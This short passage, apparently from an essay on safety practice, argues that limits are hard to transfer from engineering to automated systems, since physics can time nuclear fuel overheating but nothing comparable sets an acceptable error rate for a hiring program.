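The limits may be the hardest part to transfer. A nuclear engineer can use physics to help work out how long a crew has before fuel overheats, but no similar calculation can set an acceptable error rate for a hiring program.
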